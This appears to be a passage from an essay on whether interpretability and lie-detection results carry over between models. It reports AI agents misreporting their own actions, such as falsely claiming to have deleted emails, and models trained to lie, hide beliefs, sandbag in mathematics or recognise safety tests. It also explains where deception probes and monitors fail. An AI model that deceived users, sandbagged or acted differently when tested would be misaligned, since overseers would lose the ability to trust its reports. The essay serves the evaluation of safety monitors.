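Anyone with enough hardware could improve on this grade by extracting the task encoding from both Kimi K2 Base and Kimi K2 Thinking and adding it to shuffled prompts. If this worked in Kimi K2 Base but failed in Kimi K2 Thinking, post-training would be the likely cause. For a closed assistant, only the developer could run the test, and the last sentence of the wording would stay the same.

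### Worked case: a deception probe for a deployed agent

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each of the 477 tasks put the agent under pressure, such as a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An AI judge compared what the agent told the user with what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads. Among nine agents, the share of runs that the judge called deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

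The researchers then fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations at layer 27. They tested the probe for false claims on 332 runs by Gemini agents, 37 of which contained such a claim. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a fixed threshold it caught fewer of the false claims than readers might expect from that score.

| Neutral turns flagged | Runs with false claims caught | Honest runs of 16 turns flagged at least once |
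|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the share of single turns that the probe wrongly flags, which Zhang and colleagues used to set their thresholds. A run averages 16 turns, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If the probe flags a fraction *f* of neutral turns, and the turns are independent, it flags 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁶ of honest runs. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the true figures may be lower. If an agent made false claims in 20 of 1,000 runs, the probe at the 2% threshold would catch about 11 of them, along with roughly 270 honest runs. With only 37 positive runs, the 57% detection rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

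Suppose a company proposes this probe as a monitor for its own agent. The company is making a safety claim, but the evidence is about the probe's accuracy on someone else's agent. The most important difference is that the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed the transcript, not the activations of the agents that made the false claims.

The company could keep this arrangement and run GLM-4.7-Flash alongside its agent. The probe would stay the same, but the new transcripts would still be a risk, because the test runs came from Gemini agents and Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied both the labels and some synthetic training examples. The company could instead train a new probe on its agent's own activations, which might reveal a lie that the transcript doesn't. But the published error rates don't apply to a new probe in another model.

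### How the model came to lie

A company might reasonably hope that probes will get better as models do. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this in *Did you lie?* at the UK's AI Security Institute, using 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They instructed or pressured the models to lie about facts the models knew, and tried four detectors. Two were activation probes: the Apollo probe looks for a signal of dishonesty across the answer, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied. The third detector used the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions, and the fourth was an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

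The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine grammar when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
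|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These are medians for models of about the same size, so size can't explain the drop. Someone who extended the favourable trend to a larger model would have considered parameter count but missed the difference that mattered, which was how the model came to lie. Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo probe also did poorly when they prompted a model, rather than trained it, to hide the user's gender, so the type of lie also matters for that probe. The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

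They also found that an earlier paper on the Apollo probe had calibrated its threshold wrongly. Correcting the error lowered the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%, so the original figure was wrong even without being extrapolated to another system.

Cooney and colleagues' result refutes the claim that these probes detect lies in every model, but doesn't show that trained lies are undetectable. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used more than 150,000 examples to train probes that combine several layers. They tested these probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had that goal. They also warn that false positives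 may still be a problem in realistic use.

The claim should also state the type of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations first decide which threat concerns them.

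For another company's agent, then, the support for the GLM probe is an analogy. If the worry is an agent that learned to deceive during training, there is also some evidence against relying on it. The company could write:

> A linear probe on GLM-4.7-Flash, applied to transcripts of Gemini agents, caught 21 of 37 runs with false claims at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns. We have not measured its error rate on our agent or on agents that learned to deceive in training. We use it to choose runs for review and do not treat a low score as evidence of honesty.

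The last sentence follows Cooney and colleagues' distinction between a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they still find plausible, is that a detector is useful as one tool among several. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident statements about what a model believes, which they consider well out of reach of current methods.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

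External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. The European Union addresses it in a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only providers of models with systemic risk.

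According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to test a model under conditions that match its expected use. They must also match the abilities of people who might misuse it, and minimise the risk that the model deceives them during the test. The measures it mentions include adjusting the model's tools, surrounding software and computing time. If a company expects to sell its model as an agent with a browser, a test on short questions without tools would not be enough.

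Interpretability researchers could adopt this rule for their own results. Applying it would have exposed the weakness of the Gemini attention probes, because people do give Gemini very long inputs. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safety measures work. A probe used as a monitor needs this assessment more than most measures do, because a model update can break it.

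### The dispute over small-model research

Because so many results need a warning, researchers might do better to study only large models, and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind comes fairly close to this view. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, lists settings in which researchers are likely to find something useful, and leaves out toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small. The team objects that such models are so artificial that researchers may end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that projects on small models can be great, but holds them to a higher standard.

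Comparisons across model sizes give this view some support. The role of induction heads in learning from examples looked quite different once researchers had tested models above a billion parameters. The team also argues that the behaviour that matters now involves large models acting as agents in complex environments, with long chains of reasoning, and that most existing techniques struggle with it. One reason is that a reasoning model samples its text one token at a time, and this random step breaks methods that trace how a small change in an activation affects the final answer.

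Some problems also exist only in capable models. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. GPT-2 small doesn't recognise safety tests, so researchers couldn't have discovered this problem by studying it.

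Small models are useful because researchers can run experiments on them that are impractical on large ones. They can retrain a small model with a different random seed or different data and see what changes. Trott compared nine versions of each Pythia model, but a developer is unlikely to train a frontier model nine times to check a finding about attention heads. Public weights also let outsiders correct each other, as happened with introspection in Llama 405B. Google DeepMind attributes part of the success of Anthropic's researchers to early access to new models and private training data, which people outside the large companies can't get.

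In a September 2025 review in a machine-learning journal, Sharkey and colleagues list work on a broader range of models and model families as one of the field's open problems. That is hard to reconcile with concentrating on a few commercial systems. Studying a broader range would also make it easier to tell which findings depend on one architecture.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, because the field started from a flawed assumption. This is too strong, since researchers experimenting on Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicted how some interventions would change its answers. But the field's limited practical success gives the criticism some weight. The criticism isn't a reason to prefer large models, though, because a flawed starting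 assumption would affect work on models of any size.

Google DeepMind wants research that proves useful within about ten years. In the forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objects that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a fair defence of studying small networks out of curiosity, but it doesn't justify untested claims about frontier models.

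The two sides disagree more about the purpose of small models than about the evidence. Google DeepMind says that most findings about a model very different from future systems are not directly useful, and that their main contribution is to show which methods work. In terms of the four claims, a small model can show that a method is worth trying on a larger one, but it is much weaker evidence that the larger one contains the same mechanism. The same limit applies to today's frontier models, because the team regards even Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a stand-in for later systems that nobody can study yet.

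Google DeepMind also omits deliberately constructed models, such as those that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, from its list of useful settings, but recommends them elsewhere in the same post for tests in which researchers need to know the right answer. The lie-detection results support that recommendation. Without models trained to hide something, the published evidence would have consisted mostly of prompted lies, on which the probes appeared to work well and to improve as models became more capable.
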